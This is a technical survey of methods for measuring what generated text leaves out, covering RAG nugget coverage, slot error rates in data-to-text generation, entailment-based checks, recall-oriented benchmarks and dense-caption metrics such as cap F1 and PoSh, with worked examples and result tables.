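A RAG system can omit a fact because the search never found it or because the model left it out of the answer. A score for the finished answer can't distinguish between these causes. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates et al., 2026) adapts seven existing datasets, with 334 topics in total, to link each nugget to the documents that contain it. An evaluator can then calculate what share of the nuggets appears in the search results. Ordinary search metrics don't measure this, because ten highly relevant documents may all repeat the same fact.

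Suppose a list has 10 nuggets, the retrieved documents contain 6 of them, and the answer conveys 3 of those 6. The answer's recall is 0.30, but the search covered 0.60 of the list. The search missed four nuggets, and the answer left out three of the six it could have used. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) tests a method for choosing documents on two of the CoverageBench datasets. It uses the term "transfer rate" for the share of retrieved nuggets that reach the answer, which is 3/6, or 0.50, in this example.

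These figures depend on the links, many of which come from a language model. For the 2024 RAG questions, Samuel and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B decide which documents contained which nuggets, then compared the results with human relevance judgments. The model found 90% of the relevant documents, but people had judged 31% of the documents it linked to a nugget to be irrelevant. False links make a search look more complete than it was, so an omission caused by the search can be wrongly attributed to the writing. The researchers compared judgments of whole documents, so the error rate for individual links could be different.

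On another dataset, the model recovered 72% of the links that could be inferred from human annotations. Samuel and colleagues inspected 60 of the apparent misses and found that the document contained the nugget in only 17 of them. If that sample is typical, the model found about 90% of the true links.

The datasets also differ in what counts as a nugget. One dataset, adapted from a TREC track on fair ranking, uses attributes such as geography and popularity as "nuggets", so *Decompose, Estimate, Select* excludes it. On three other sets of topics, *Search for Coverage* (2026) found that search systems differed less in nugget coverage than in relevance, and that a small model covered more nuggets than some larger ones. A system's relevance score is therefore an unreliable guide to how many facts it will retrieve for the writer.

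## Checking every slot when the full input is known

Nugget lists have gaps because people or models compile them from whatever they happen to find. When a program has to express everything in a table or a list of attributes, the input itself is a complete answer key. An evaluator can then count omissions exactly, if there is a reliable way to tell whether a text expresses a given slot.

### The E2E challenge and the slot error rate

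The E2E challenge tested programs that write restaurant descriptions from inputs with up to eight slots: the venue's name, type, food, price range, customer rating and area, whether it suits families, and a nearby landmark. E2E stands for "end-to-end", meaning that the programs learn from inputs paired with human-written texts, without labels showing which words express which slot. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* that 17 institutions submitted 62 systems. They examined 20 of these closely, along with their own baseline, TGen.

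One input had three slots: the name Cotto, the type "coffee shop" and the landmark The Bakers. Three systems each made a different kind of error:

| Output | Error |
|---|---|
| "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | Missing slot: the type |
| Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers with low prices (paraphrased) | Added slot: the price range |
| "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | Wrong value: the type |

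The slot error rate counts all three kinds:

- slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong) / slots in the input

Each output above has a rate of 1/3, or 0.33. Given a four-slot input about a coffee shop called Clowns, one system wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The type is wrong and the customer rating is missing, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.50. The version used in the challenge also counts repeated slots as errors. Because the rate combines omissions with other errors, measuring omission requires a separate count of missing slots.

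### How often the systems dropped slots

Dušek and colleagues estimated the share of faulty outputs in two ways. Crowd workers compared outputs with their inputs, and a script searched the outputs for known ways of expressing each slot. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one omission for five of the systems:

| System | Crowd workers | Script |
|---|---|---|
| TUDA, which fills in handwritten templates | 7% | 0% |
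| Slug, the overall winner | 18% | 8% |
| TGen, the baseline | 24% | 18% |
| Chen | 62% | 89% |
| Sheff2 | 65% | 94% |

By either count, the median system left something out of about a quarter of its outputs. According to the crowd workers, every system except TUDA omitted information more often than it added information. Neither count is exact. The organizers didn't check the workers' accuracy, and a later paper by two researchers, one of them an organizer, calls the ratings unreliable because they overestimate errors. The script recognizes only the phrasings on its list, and TUDA's perfect result is partly due to how few phrasings its templates use.

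Sheff2 came first for naturalness, even though it omitted information more often than any other system. The people who rated naturalness saw only the output, so they could not tell what was missing. Other workers, who also saw the input, rated overall quality, and there Sheff2 shared last place.

The systems that did well usually had some safeguard against omission. Templates guarantee that each slot has a place in the text. Several neural systems, including Slug and TGen, generated multiple candidate descriptions, checked each against the input and penalized those with missing slots. None of the systems in the bottom two quality groups had such a check.

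### Training texts that taught systems to omit

The systems learned from descriptions that crowd workers wrote for two cents each. Workers were told to mention every slot but faced no penalty for skipping one. About a fifth of the inputs were pictures, which can't easily show that a venue is a restaurant. In a random sample of 50 descriptions, Dušek and colleagues found that 11 left something out and 9 added something. They found no omissions in samples of the same size from two older restaurant datasets.

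If many inputs list a price range and the matching texts never mention it, a program can learn that prices are optional. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested this explanation by cleaning the data. The training texts had a slot error rate of 17.7%. Instead of rewriting them, the researchers used a script to correct the inputs. If a text didn't mention the price, for example, the script deleted the price from its input. They then retrained TGen, with and without its check on candidate outputs, and measured the slot error rate on the original test inputs:

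| Training data | TGen without the check | TGen with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Corrected for added slots only | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Corrected for missing slots only | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Nearly all of the original errors were omissions, which account for 15.77 of the 15.94 points in the first row. Correcting the missing slots removed most of these errors, while correcting the added slots had little effect. Cleaning the data helped more than the check did.

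The same script cleaned the data and scored the outputs, which could have favoured the retrained systems, so the researchers read 100 outputs from each version of TGen with the check. They found 22 missing slots after training on the original data, one after training on data with the missing slots corrected, and none after training on fully corrected data.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Cleaning raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, so some of the gain may come from greater variety. On a cleaned test set, the rate for TGen with its check fell from 4.05% to 0.87%, a smaller improvement than on the original test set. A second neural system, SC-LSTM, performed poorly throughout and hardly benefited from cleaning.

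### Pattern matching and entailment

Dušek and colleagues checked the script's results by hand and found mistakes in 2 of 400 system outputs and 39 of 200 human-written texts. People tend to vary their wording more than programs, which often reuse common phrases. The script failed, for example, to recognize that "for all the family" means a restaurant is family-friendly. Someone also has to write new patterns for every new subject.

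Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, replaced the patterns with a general test of meaning. This is the proposal that van Deemter later examined, and it has three steps:

1. A template turns each slot into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. A language model trained to recognize entailment reads the generated text and judges whether each slot sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The check records an omission unless "follows" is the most probable answer.
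3. The model then works in the other direction, judging whether the text follows from all the slot sentences together. If it doesn't, the check records a hallucination.

In one example, the input describes Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and a program writes, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the riverside location follows from this text, but only 0.04 that Blue Spice being a pub does, so the check reports the type as omitted. The probability that the text follows from the input was 0.11, because the input contains nothing about children. A wrong value also counts as an omission, since the sentence stating the correct value doesn't follow from the text.

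Dušek and Kasner compared both methods with expert annotations. The table gives the share of texts that each method correctly classified as faultless or faulty:

| Method | 400 system outputs | 200 human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching script | 99.5% | 88.5% |
| Entailment check, eight handwritten templates | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| Entailment check, one generic template | 83.3% | 64.0% |

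On system outputs, the entailment check was almost as accurate as a script written for the task, and it needed only eight handwritten templates. Of the outputs it flagged, 84% were actually faulty when it used these templates, compared with only 36% when it used a generic template ("The area of Blue Spice is riverside").

Many of the errors occurred because the model did not recognize wording that people accept as equivalent. It treated "adult only" as a hallucination when the input ruled out families, and it rejected "cheap" for a price below £20. On a second dataset, built from encyclopedia facts, it reported an omission because a text named Asterix without the label "comicsCharacter" that followed the name in the data. It could also be too lenient, accepting "a moderate restaurant" as a statement about price. Still, when Dušek and Kasner examined 100 restaurant descriptions on which the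 two methods disagreed, the entailment check was right in 45 cases and the script in 34.

They reserve the two-way check for programs that have to state the whole input, as van Deemter later does. Dejl and colleagues nevertheless use entailment to find facts missing from free text, after choosing which facts to look for.

### Newer checkers and newer models

Current language models can check each slot when given the input. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) trained small models to label each input fact as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra facts in the text. On texts based on encyclopedia data, these models identified omitted facts with an F1 of 92% to 98%. GPT-5.1, prompted without further training, reached 82%, and the older GPT-4.1 only 31%.

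Extra facts were harder to identify than missing ones. GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 18% on them, and the best trained model reached 82%. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, where gaps were harder to catch than extra entries. The results probably differ because here the checker is given every required fact but must find the extra ones in the text and write them out. The scores come from artificial errors, and omissions by real systems may be less clear-cut. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created most omissions by adding facts to the input and leaving the text unchanged, and they trained their models on errors made in the same way.

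The systems being checked have improved too. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine open models turned sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences in four languages. The two largest left out a fact in 0.3% to 0.5% of their outputs, depending on whether the models took the facts to be true, false or fictional. The three smallest did so in 7% to 10%.

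A judge model, Kimi K3, found these errors. On a sample that people also rated, its faithfulness scores, from 1 to 5, matched theirs about two thirds of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between large and small models is wide enough to remain even if the judge made many mistakes. An earlier judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, agreed with people much less often, especially on texts not used to tune its prompt.

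### A complete record of Formula 1 decisions

Large models rarely leave out a fact when they have to state all of them, but they may leave out many more when they have to choose which to include. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested this with questions about Formula 1 strategy, such as why a driver changed tyres when he did. The benchmark has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, although an earlier abstract gives 150 races. Each question comes with timing data on tyres, pit stops, gaps between cars and safety-car periods.

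A program uses fixed rules to derive a list of relevant facts from the data. For a question about tyre strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of tyre type and the driver's finishing position. Other questions concern an "undercut", in which a driver tries to get ahead of a rival by stopping first, or an "overcut", in which the driver stays out longer. For these, the list contains both drivers' pit laps, the move, its outcome and the time gained.

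A language model extracts the factual claims from each answer. The program then checks the claims against the data to calculate precision and against the list to calculate recall. Santillana aimed to show that evaluations based on precision alone favour models that say little.

Santillana tested six leading models of the time on a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The prompt asked for an explanation based only on the data and set no length. The Portuguese and English results differ considerably:

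| Model | Portuguese precision | Portuguese recall | Portuguese F1 | English precision | English recall | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
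| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

The study's headline result, that the most precise model covered less than half of the relevant facts and ranked last by F1, holds only in Portuguese. Even there, grok-4.3 was only 0.001 more precise than gpt-5.5, and its F1 was within 0.04 of four other models' scores. In English, grok-4.3 had the highest F1, and in Spanish it was the most precise and had the second-highest F1.

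There is stronger evidence for the broader conclusion that the rankings by precision and by F1 differed in all three languages. Claude was the least precise model in Portuguese but had by far the highest F1, because it made about 12 claims per answer while grok-4.3 made about four. The English scores of grok-4.3 and DeepSeek are less comparable with the others because a content filter on their hosting platform blocked 71 of the 207 questions.

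Santillana repeated the test with US weather forecasts, using 150 records per language and five of the models. The relevant facts were the temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and state of the sky. Grok-4.3 was again the most precise model in each language, with a precision of 0.94 to 0.98, but it covered about half of the facts. By F1 it ranked between second and fourth of the five. Santillana attributes the milder effect to the shorter records, which leave less to omit.

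### Asking the models to be thorough

To test whether recall was low because the first prompt hadn't asked for a complete answer, Santillana gave five of the models a second English prompt that asked for every supportable fact and named the kinds of fact on the list. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. It rose for gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro and fell for the other three, with grok-4.3 dropping from 0.84 to 0.27.

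Santillana concludes that the prompt did not cause the low coverage. The second prompt did fail to close the gap, but grok-4.3's large drop is a strange response to a request for more facts and may have another cause. Santillana reports that it had at one point counted failed claim extractions as zeros, which lowered recall and reversed a ranking until a rescoring corrected it. A reasoning model had also needed a higher output limit to keep its answers from being cut short. Either kind of fault could make a thorough answer look incomplete, though there is no direct evidence that one affected this test.

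Training closed the gap that remained after prompting. Santillana trained several small models on template-written explanations that state the key facts. All of them, including one with only a billion parameters, reached an F1 of about 0.98 in English with fewer than six claims per answer. High recall therefore doesn't require long answers if a model has learned what the list contains. As Santillana acknowledges, the models may have done little more than learn the templates. Their scores resemble the high scores Crucible achieved once it had the assessors' nuggets.

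### Who decided what was relevant

Santillana calls the record complete, meaning that it contains every fact the rules were designed to extract. A good explanation may not need all of those facts, and it may need others. Suppose a driver stopped on lap 20 because a safety car had slowed the field, so the driver would lose less time than usual. An answer that gives this reason gets credit for the lap but not for the safety car, which is in the data but not in the record. An answer that recites the pit laps, tyre types and finishing position can have perfect recall without explaining the decision.

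The same restriction affects precision. One model named a driver and described a swing in the title fight, neither of which was in its data. Its answer still received a perfect precision score because the claim extractor covers only the kinds of fact on Santillana's list. Santillana's other checks don't establish that these are the relevant kinds. Using a second extractor, built on a different company's model, produced the same ranking of systems, which shows only that the scoring is fairly consistent.

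Another approach is to let a judge decide which omissions count. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) tells the judge to treat every input fact as important in descriptions based on Wikidata, a database of general facts. For weather forecasts, ice hockey reports and other texts that have to select from their input, it tells the judge to consider only the important content. A forecast could then omit an unremarkable wind speed without losing points, whereas Santillana's method would count it as missing.

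That flexibility makes the answer key depend on the judge. In an online discussion of *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, one commenter pointed out that if a model decides which facts are relevant, the coverage score leaves out any relevant facts the model overlooks. Fixed rules avoid this and apply the same standard to every answer, but they reflect one researcher's view of what an explanation should contain. Santillana leaves a comparison with human judges to future work.

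## Detailed human captions as the answer key: PixMo-Cap and its predecessors

A photograph doesn't come with a list of its contents, so to measure what a caption omits, somebody has to look at the image and write the answer key. People who are asked for a caption usually write very little. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared short captions with 500 photographs to which annotators had given about 200 labels each. The photographs had 8.04 main objects on average, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Captions in COCO, a widely used image collection, average 11 words. An answer key made from such captions would lack most of the objects, and a model would get no credit for describing them correctly.

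Researchers have therefore collected dense captions, long descriptions meant to cover objects, attributes, positions, text and background. It is hard to get people to record more than the obvious details.

### Regions, drafts, revisions and speech

Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens*, had workers describe images region by region. For their dataset, Densely Captioned Images (DCI), software outlined the objects in each image and their parts, such as a building and its windows. A worker wrote a short caption for the whole image, then described each region, parts before wholes, and finally wrote an overall description that paid attention to how the regions relate. The dataset has 7,805 images, with an average of 1,111 words each. That average overstates the content because, as Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) point out in *ImageInWords*, the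 full text includes labels, filler and sentences that largely repeat each other.

Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *DOCCI*, divided the work into stages because their pilot studies showed that writing a detailed description from scratch tired even expert annotators. Annotators first wrote short notes on the main objects, then combined the notes into a draft, and then added colours, textures and relationships. The descriptions average 136 words, slightly fewer than the 145 in DCI's overall descriptions.

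One of the researchers took all the photographs and deliberately included groups of similar ones, such as the same cats in different poses. Given one description and five similar images, people picked the right image 97.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain distinctive details, but weaker evidence that they are complete, since one unusual detail can be enough to identify an image.

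For the ImageInWords dataset, Garg and colleagues had a model draft captions for each object and for the whole image, then had annotators correct and extend the text one after another. Annotators working separately would have produced three descriptions of about 170 words, each taking about 800 seconds. Working in sequence, they produced a single description with about 20% more text in 30% less time. The finished descriptions average about 217 words.

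The project began with three rounds of revision and reduced the number once successive versions became very similar. The similarity may mean that little was left to add or that the second annotator accepted the text without searching the image for gaps, and the similarity score doesn't show which.

The largest of these datasets relies on speech. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, describe PixMo-Cap, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected to train Molmo, a family of open models that take images and text as input. Annotators who have to type a long caption tend to cover a few prominent things, and typing takes time. They can also paste in the output of a commercial model, which Ai2 wanted to keep out of its data. So the annotators talked, and the recording served as proof that a person had done the work. At first, three people described each image for at least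 60 seconds. Later, one person spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, according to Deitke and colleagues, just as good. The annotators had seven questions to answer as they spoke:

1. What does the image seem to show at first?
2. Which objects does it contain, and how many of each?
3. If there is any writing, how does it read?
4. Where is each object?
5. Which less obvious details can you see?
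6. What does the background contain?
7. Which colours and what style does the image have?

Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model without access to the image then merged each image's transcripts into one caption, or tidied the transcript if there was only one. PixMo-Cap covers 712,000 images, and its captions average 196 words, about 18 times as many as COCO's. Some of that difference probably comes from the seven questions rather than from the use of speech.

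### What the annotators still leave out

All four methods leave gaps, some of them by design. DCI's software discards very small regions and misses others, and workers could mark a region as "uninteresting" and give it only a label. Urbanek and colleagues say the region descriptions should not be expected to cover everything in an image. ImageInWords told its annotators to include only what they could deduce from visual cues and to favour precision when in doubt, which keeps out errors but also details that are hard to make out.

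Other gaps appear only when the same image is described again. Garg and colleagues used their own process to write new descriptions of 112 DCI images and 100 DOCCI images, then had people compare them with the old ones. People judged the new description more comprehensive for 71% of the DCI images and 52% of the DOCCI images, and the old one more comprehensive for 10% of each. DOCCI's descriptions are nearly always enough to identify the right photograph, but about half of them left out enough for readers to notice when comparing the two.

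Some kinds of detail are also much rarer than others. Onoe and colleagues found colour in 97% of the DOCCI descriptions, but a count of objects in 55%, texture in 26% and written text in 23%. Many photographs contain no text, so the last figure doesn't measure how often annotators left it out.

A gap in the answer key can make a correct caption look wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a man selling oranges from a green cart, with a cat asleep underneath, and none of the annotators mentions the cat. If a model mentions it, an evaluator who has only the annotators' words can't tell whether the model made it up. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a study of detailed captions for video with sound, lists this problem among its limitations. Its benchmark can penalize a model that gets a listed detail wrong, but the study found no reliable way to penalize unrelated content, because some content that looks unrelated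 is in the recording but missing from the reference.

### How cap F1 is calculated

Deitke and colleagues needed a score for dense captions while they were designing Molmo, and called theirs cap F1. The test set has 1,500 images, which the researchers chose by hand and kept out of PixMo-Cap. Each image has up to six spoken transcripts, and these are the answer key. GPT-4o does the judging:

1. It lists all the distinct atomic statements in the model's caption. An atomic statement is a single small claim, such as "the cart is green".
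2. It makes a second list of the atomic statements in the transcripts.
3. It matches the statements on the two lists. Recall is the share of transcript statements that have a match.
4. It reads the raw transcripts again and decides whether each caption statement is consistent or inconsistent with them. Precision is the share that is consistent.
5. The evaluator averages precision over all the images, does the same for recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

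Precision and recall therefore count different things. In their textbook definitions, both use the same set of matches, but here a statement can be consistent with the transcripts without matching any item on the list taken from them.

Suppose that the transcripts for the orange seller yield 20 statements and the caption has 10. Six transcript statements have a match, and eight caption statements are consistent. Recall is 6/20 = 0.30, precision is 8/10 = 0.80, and F1 is 0.44. The caption could then grow in two ways:

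| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Ten safe statements added, such as "the scene has several objects" | 18/20 = 0.90 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Four informative statements added, each matching a new item | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.63 |

Safe statements raise precision without changing recall. They improve F1 little here because recall is so low that even perfect precision would raise F1 only to 0.46. However, the second caption would seem the best of the three to anyone who looked only at precision.

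The definition also doesn't specify what "consistent" means, so the result depends on how GPT-4o interprets the word in each case. If a statement is consistent whenever nothing in the transcripts contradicts it, the cat passes, but so would a dog that isn't in the image. If the transcripts must support the statement, both count as errors.

Averaging precision and recall across captions before taking the harmonic mean has a smaller effect. If one caption has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.8, their F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.69, which average 0.51. Averaging first gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.62. A model whose captions are sometimes too short and sometimes inaccurate therefore scores higher than the average F1 of its captions.

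### Length hints

How much a caption covers depends partly on how long the writer meant it to be, since two people who see the same things in a photograph may describe them at different lengths. During Molmo's first stage of training, the prompt usually includes a hint about how long the caption should be. To compute the hint, random noise with a standard deviation of 25 characters is added to the caption's length in characters, and the result is divided by 15 and rounded down. A 1,000-character caption with noise of +20 gets a hint of 68. The noise makes the hint a guideline, so the model can still write a shorter caption for a very plain image. One training example in ten has no hint, so that the model remains able to choose a length for itself.

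After training, the hint controls caption length. Deitke and colleagues found that the average caption came within 10 characters of the requested length. A short hint lowers recall because the model describes fewer things, but precision can rise because those things are prominent and easy to recognize. A longer hint raises recall, but the model also describes small or unclear details, where it makes more mistakes. Ai2 used a hint of 65, or about 975 characters, when comparing different versions of Molmo.

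Training with hints raised cap F1 from 53.0 to 54.1 and the average on 11 benchmarks, mostly tests of answering questions about images, from 76.2 to 76.9. A plausible explanation is that the hint tells the model how long the annotator's caption was, which can't be predicted from the image. A better choice of length at test time is probably not the main reason, since the trained model scored about the same with a hint of 65 as with none, and the 11 benchmarks don't involve captions of a set length.

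### What the training data did to the score

In the same 2024 experiments, Deitke and colleagues trained a version of Molmo with 7 billion parameters on different sets of captions:

| Captions used in the first stage of training | Cap F1 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| PixMo-Cap, raw transcripts and cleaned captions | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| PixMo-Cap, cleaned captions only | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| PixMo-Cap, raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
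| GPT-4o captions of the PixMo-Cap images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| A quarter of PixMo-Cap (178,000 images) | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| ShareGPT4V and ShareGPT4o (158,000 images) | 36.3 | 74.9 |

The ShareGPT captions also come from OpenAI models, but they describe other images. Their score of 36.3 is the most striking in the table but also the least reliable, because the test images and transcripts were collected in much the same way as PixMo-Cap. A model trained on PixMo-Cap has therefore practised describing the kinds of things in the answer key. Deitke and colleagues call the ShareGPT score out-of-domain and not directly comparable with the others. On the benchmark average, the gap between ShareGPT and a similar amount of PixMo-Cap is only 1.4 points.

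The GPT-4o row supports the same conclusion. The model trained on GPT-4o's captions had a slightly lower cap F1 than the one trained on human captions of the same images, but it had a higher benchmark average, and people preferred it in 55% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. So a difference of about one point in cap F1 may reflect how closely a model's choice of details resembles that of Ai2's annotators.

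A model trained only on raw transcripts scored nine points lower than one trained on both transcripts and cleaned captions. The answer key itself consists of raw transcripts, so resemblance to it can't explain this gap. One likely reason is that many cleaned captions merge what three people said, so they contain more than any one transcript does. The model's benchmark average was almost the same, which suggests that it had learned to recognize nearly as much but included less of it in its captions.

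Ai2 used cap F1 to guide most of its design decisions for Molmo. It checked the metric against the researchers' own impressions of caption quality and, at the end of the project, against the 11 benchmarks. Across 22 experiments, cap F1 had a correlation of 0.82 with the benchmark average, which makes it a useful and inexpensive signal during development. Neither check involved people identifying what particular captions left out, as some later evaluations do, so there is little evidence on how well the recall figure for a single image matches what a reader would find missing.

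### From images to video

Ai2 kept the data and the metric for its next generation of models. For *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) again began training with PixMo-Cap and length hints, and they extended the spoken method to video. Annotators described short clips aloud, then summarized the whole video. Because narrators concentrate on events and miss small visual details, the researchers had the original Molmo caption individual frames and used a language model to merge those captions with the human ones. The merged captions average 924 words per video.

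A model trained on the human narration alone had a recall of 13.3%, a precision of 66.7% and an F1 of 22.1. Merging the frame captions into the training captions raised recall to 25.4% and F1 to 35.5, but lowered precision to 59.5%.

Part of the fall in precision may be an artefact of the metric. The video version uses 693 videos with at least four human captions each, and GPT-4.1 as the judge. It counts a statement as correct only if it also appears in the human captions, whereas the image version required only that it be consistent with them. The stricter rule no longer rewards safe statements or inventions that no caption contradicts, but it also counts every true detail that the annotators overlooked as an error. A model trained on frame-by-frame detail will produce many of those details.

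Clark and colleagues also had people choose between pairs of captions and converted the choices into ratings, where a higher number means that people preferred the model more often. The ratings and F1 disagree considerably for these models from 2025:

| Model | Video caption F1 | Human rating for captions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.6 | 1086 |
| GPT-5 | 50.1 | 1136 |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.2 | 1049 |
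| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 1148 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.0 | 1126 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.7 | 1105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.0 | 1009 |

Qwen3-VL-8B covered far less of the answer key than Molmo2-8B by this measure, but people preferred its captions. The ratings cover only 51 videos, so small differences mean little. The annotators' comments suggest one reason for the preference, that Molmo2 sometimes ends a long caption with repetitive or nonsensical text. Repetition annoys readers but barely affects the metric, because the judge lists only distinct statements. People may also prefer a shorter caption that leaves out minor details, but each omission lowers the recall score.

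The metric detected a loss that barely showed up in other tests. When Clark and colleagues compressed each video frame more heavily, the average on video questions fell only from 64.8 to 64.3, while caption F1 fell from 39.5 to 37.0. Most of the questions can be answered without the small details that a dense caption needs.

Other researchers have used human captions to find out why a score improved. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains captioning models with rewards and tests them on 160 images with human-written captions. A model can reduce its hallucinations by recognizing what is in the image more accurately or by saying less. Only the second increases omissions, so a complete reference caption helps distinguish them. The distinction matters because one of the study's grading prompts, which has no reference caption, tells the judge to penalize hallucination more than omission. A model trained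 on such grades has an incentive to leave out doubtful details.

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) starts from the model's caption instead of a separate human one. People correct the model's captions of videos, and their corrections are used to measure hallucination and omission separately. The evaluator doesn't have to guess whether a cat that a human caption leaves out is real, because the person making the corrections can look at the video. A missing detail still counts only if that person notices it.

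## Marking omissions phrase by phrase: DOCENT and PoSh

To check whether a coverage score is right about a single caption, researchers need people to mark what that caption left out. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) collected such marks for descriptions of art. They released them in a dataset called DOCENT and used them to test their automatic metric, also called PoSh.

DOCENT contains 1,750 paintings, sketches, prints and sculptures from the US National Gallery of Art. Each work has a reference description that an expert wrote for people who can't see it. The descriptions cover features such as clothing, posture, position and gaze. They contain an average of 161 objects, attributes and relations each, compared with 66 in DOCCI and 113 in ImageInWords.

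### How the students marked omissions

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Molmo, described 100 of the artworks. Ananthram and colleagues then hired 24 art history students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Half of them marked 300 descriptions of 75 artworks phrase by phrase. A student looked at the artwork, read the expert's description and the model's, and highlighted the mistakes in the model's text. The student then highlighted every phrase in the expert's text that the model's text did not convey. Each description took about 18 minutes.

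Before looking for omissions, the students had to mentally correct the model's mistakes. If the expert mentions a blue coat, a model that writes "a red coat" has made one mistake, and a model that writes "a coat" has made one omission. Without this rule, the first model would also lose credit for omitting the colour blue, which would give vague descriptions an advantage.

GPT-4o covered the most. The share of the expert text that students did not mark as missing was 50.1% for GPT-4o, 46.8% for Molmo, 46.2% for Claude and 35.9% for LLaVA. (Elsewhere the paper reports 44.0% coverage for GPT-4o.) These percentages count words or parts of words, so a detail expressed in a long phrase weighs more than one expressed in a single word.

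The percentages also depend on how strict the students were. An art historian who writes museum descriptions professionally marked 20 of the same model descriptions. The students had highlighted 93% of the omissions the expert found, but also much more. Some of them marked "women" as missing when a model wrote "figures", and if an object was missing, they marked all of its attributes too. By the expert's standard, every model would have scored higher on coverage.

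Agreement between students had an F1 of about 0.75 for omissions and 0.61 for mistakes, where two phrases matched if at least half of their words overlapped. The figure for omissions is inflated because the students highlighted half or more of the typical expert description, so many of their phrases would have overlapped by chance.

The other 12 students compared descriptions in pairs, spending about five minutes on each of 600 pairs. They judged which description had fewer mistakes, which had fewer omissions and which was better overall, and whether the difference was slight or large. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for mistakes, 0.46 for overall quality and 0.41 for omissions. Ananthram and colleagues consider these levels unsurprising because a comparison requires weighing errors against each other. Two students may agree that one description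 of a bird of prey omits the fish in its talons and the other omits the landscape, yet disagree about which omission is worse.

### Scene graphs as the answer key

PoSh is meant to replace this manual work. It compares the generated description with the expert's and doesn't use the image. The answer key takes the form of a scene graph, a record of the objects in a text, their attributes and the relations between them. The metric has three steps:

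1. Software parses the grammar of both texts and extracts a scene graph from each. It merges different mentions of the same thing, so that "a woman in white" and a later "she" become one object.
2. A language model, Qwen3-14B, looks for each element of the expert's graph in the generated description and rates its presence from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit). It then looks for each element of the generated description's graph in the expert's text.
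3. The program averages each set of ratings. The first average is the omission score, where higher means more complete, and the second is the mistake score.

It is difficult to make sure that a question is about the right object. If a painting shows four men, asking whether "the man" is tall is no use, because the question could refer to any of them. The program therefore tries more specific names, such as "the man on the horse", until the model finds one that fits someone in the other text. Then it asks about that man's attributes and relations.

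Two earlier metrics, SPICE and CAPTURE, also use scene graphs, but they don't track which object a detail belongs to. Ananthram and colleagues give the example of a painting in which a man on the right pours water. One model-generated description is correct, and another says the central figure is pouring. Seven other methods, including SPICE, CAPTURE and a language model acting as judge, ranked the wrong description higher.

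A simplified version shows how PoSh catches the error. Suppose the expert writes, "The man in the centre, in a white cloth, bows his head. The man on the right, in a blue robe, pours water." The model writes, "In the centre, a man in a white cloth pours water. On the right is a man in a blue robe." The ratings might be:

| Element of the expert's description | Rating in the model's description |
|---|---|
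| There is a man in the centre | 5 |
| The man in the centre wears a white cloth | 5 |
| The man in the centre bows his head | 1 |
| There is a man on the right | 5 |
| The man on the right wears a blue robe | 5 |
| The man on the right pours water | 1 |

The omission score is 22/6, or 3.67. A metric that only checked whether anybody pours water would give the last element a 5, for a score of 26/6, or 4.33. The mistake score compares the model's text against the expert's. Of the model's five elements, only the pouring by the central man is absent from the expert's text, so the mistake score is 21/5, or 4.20.

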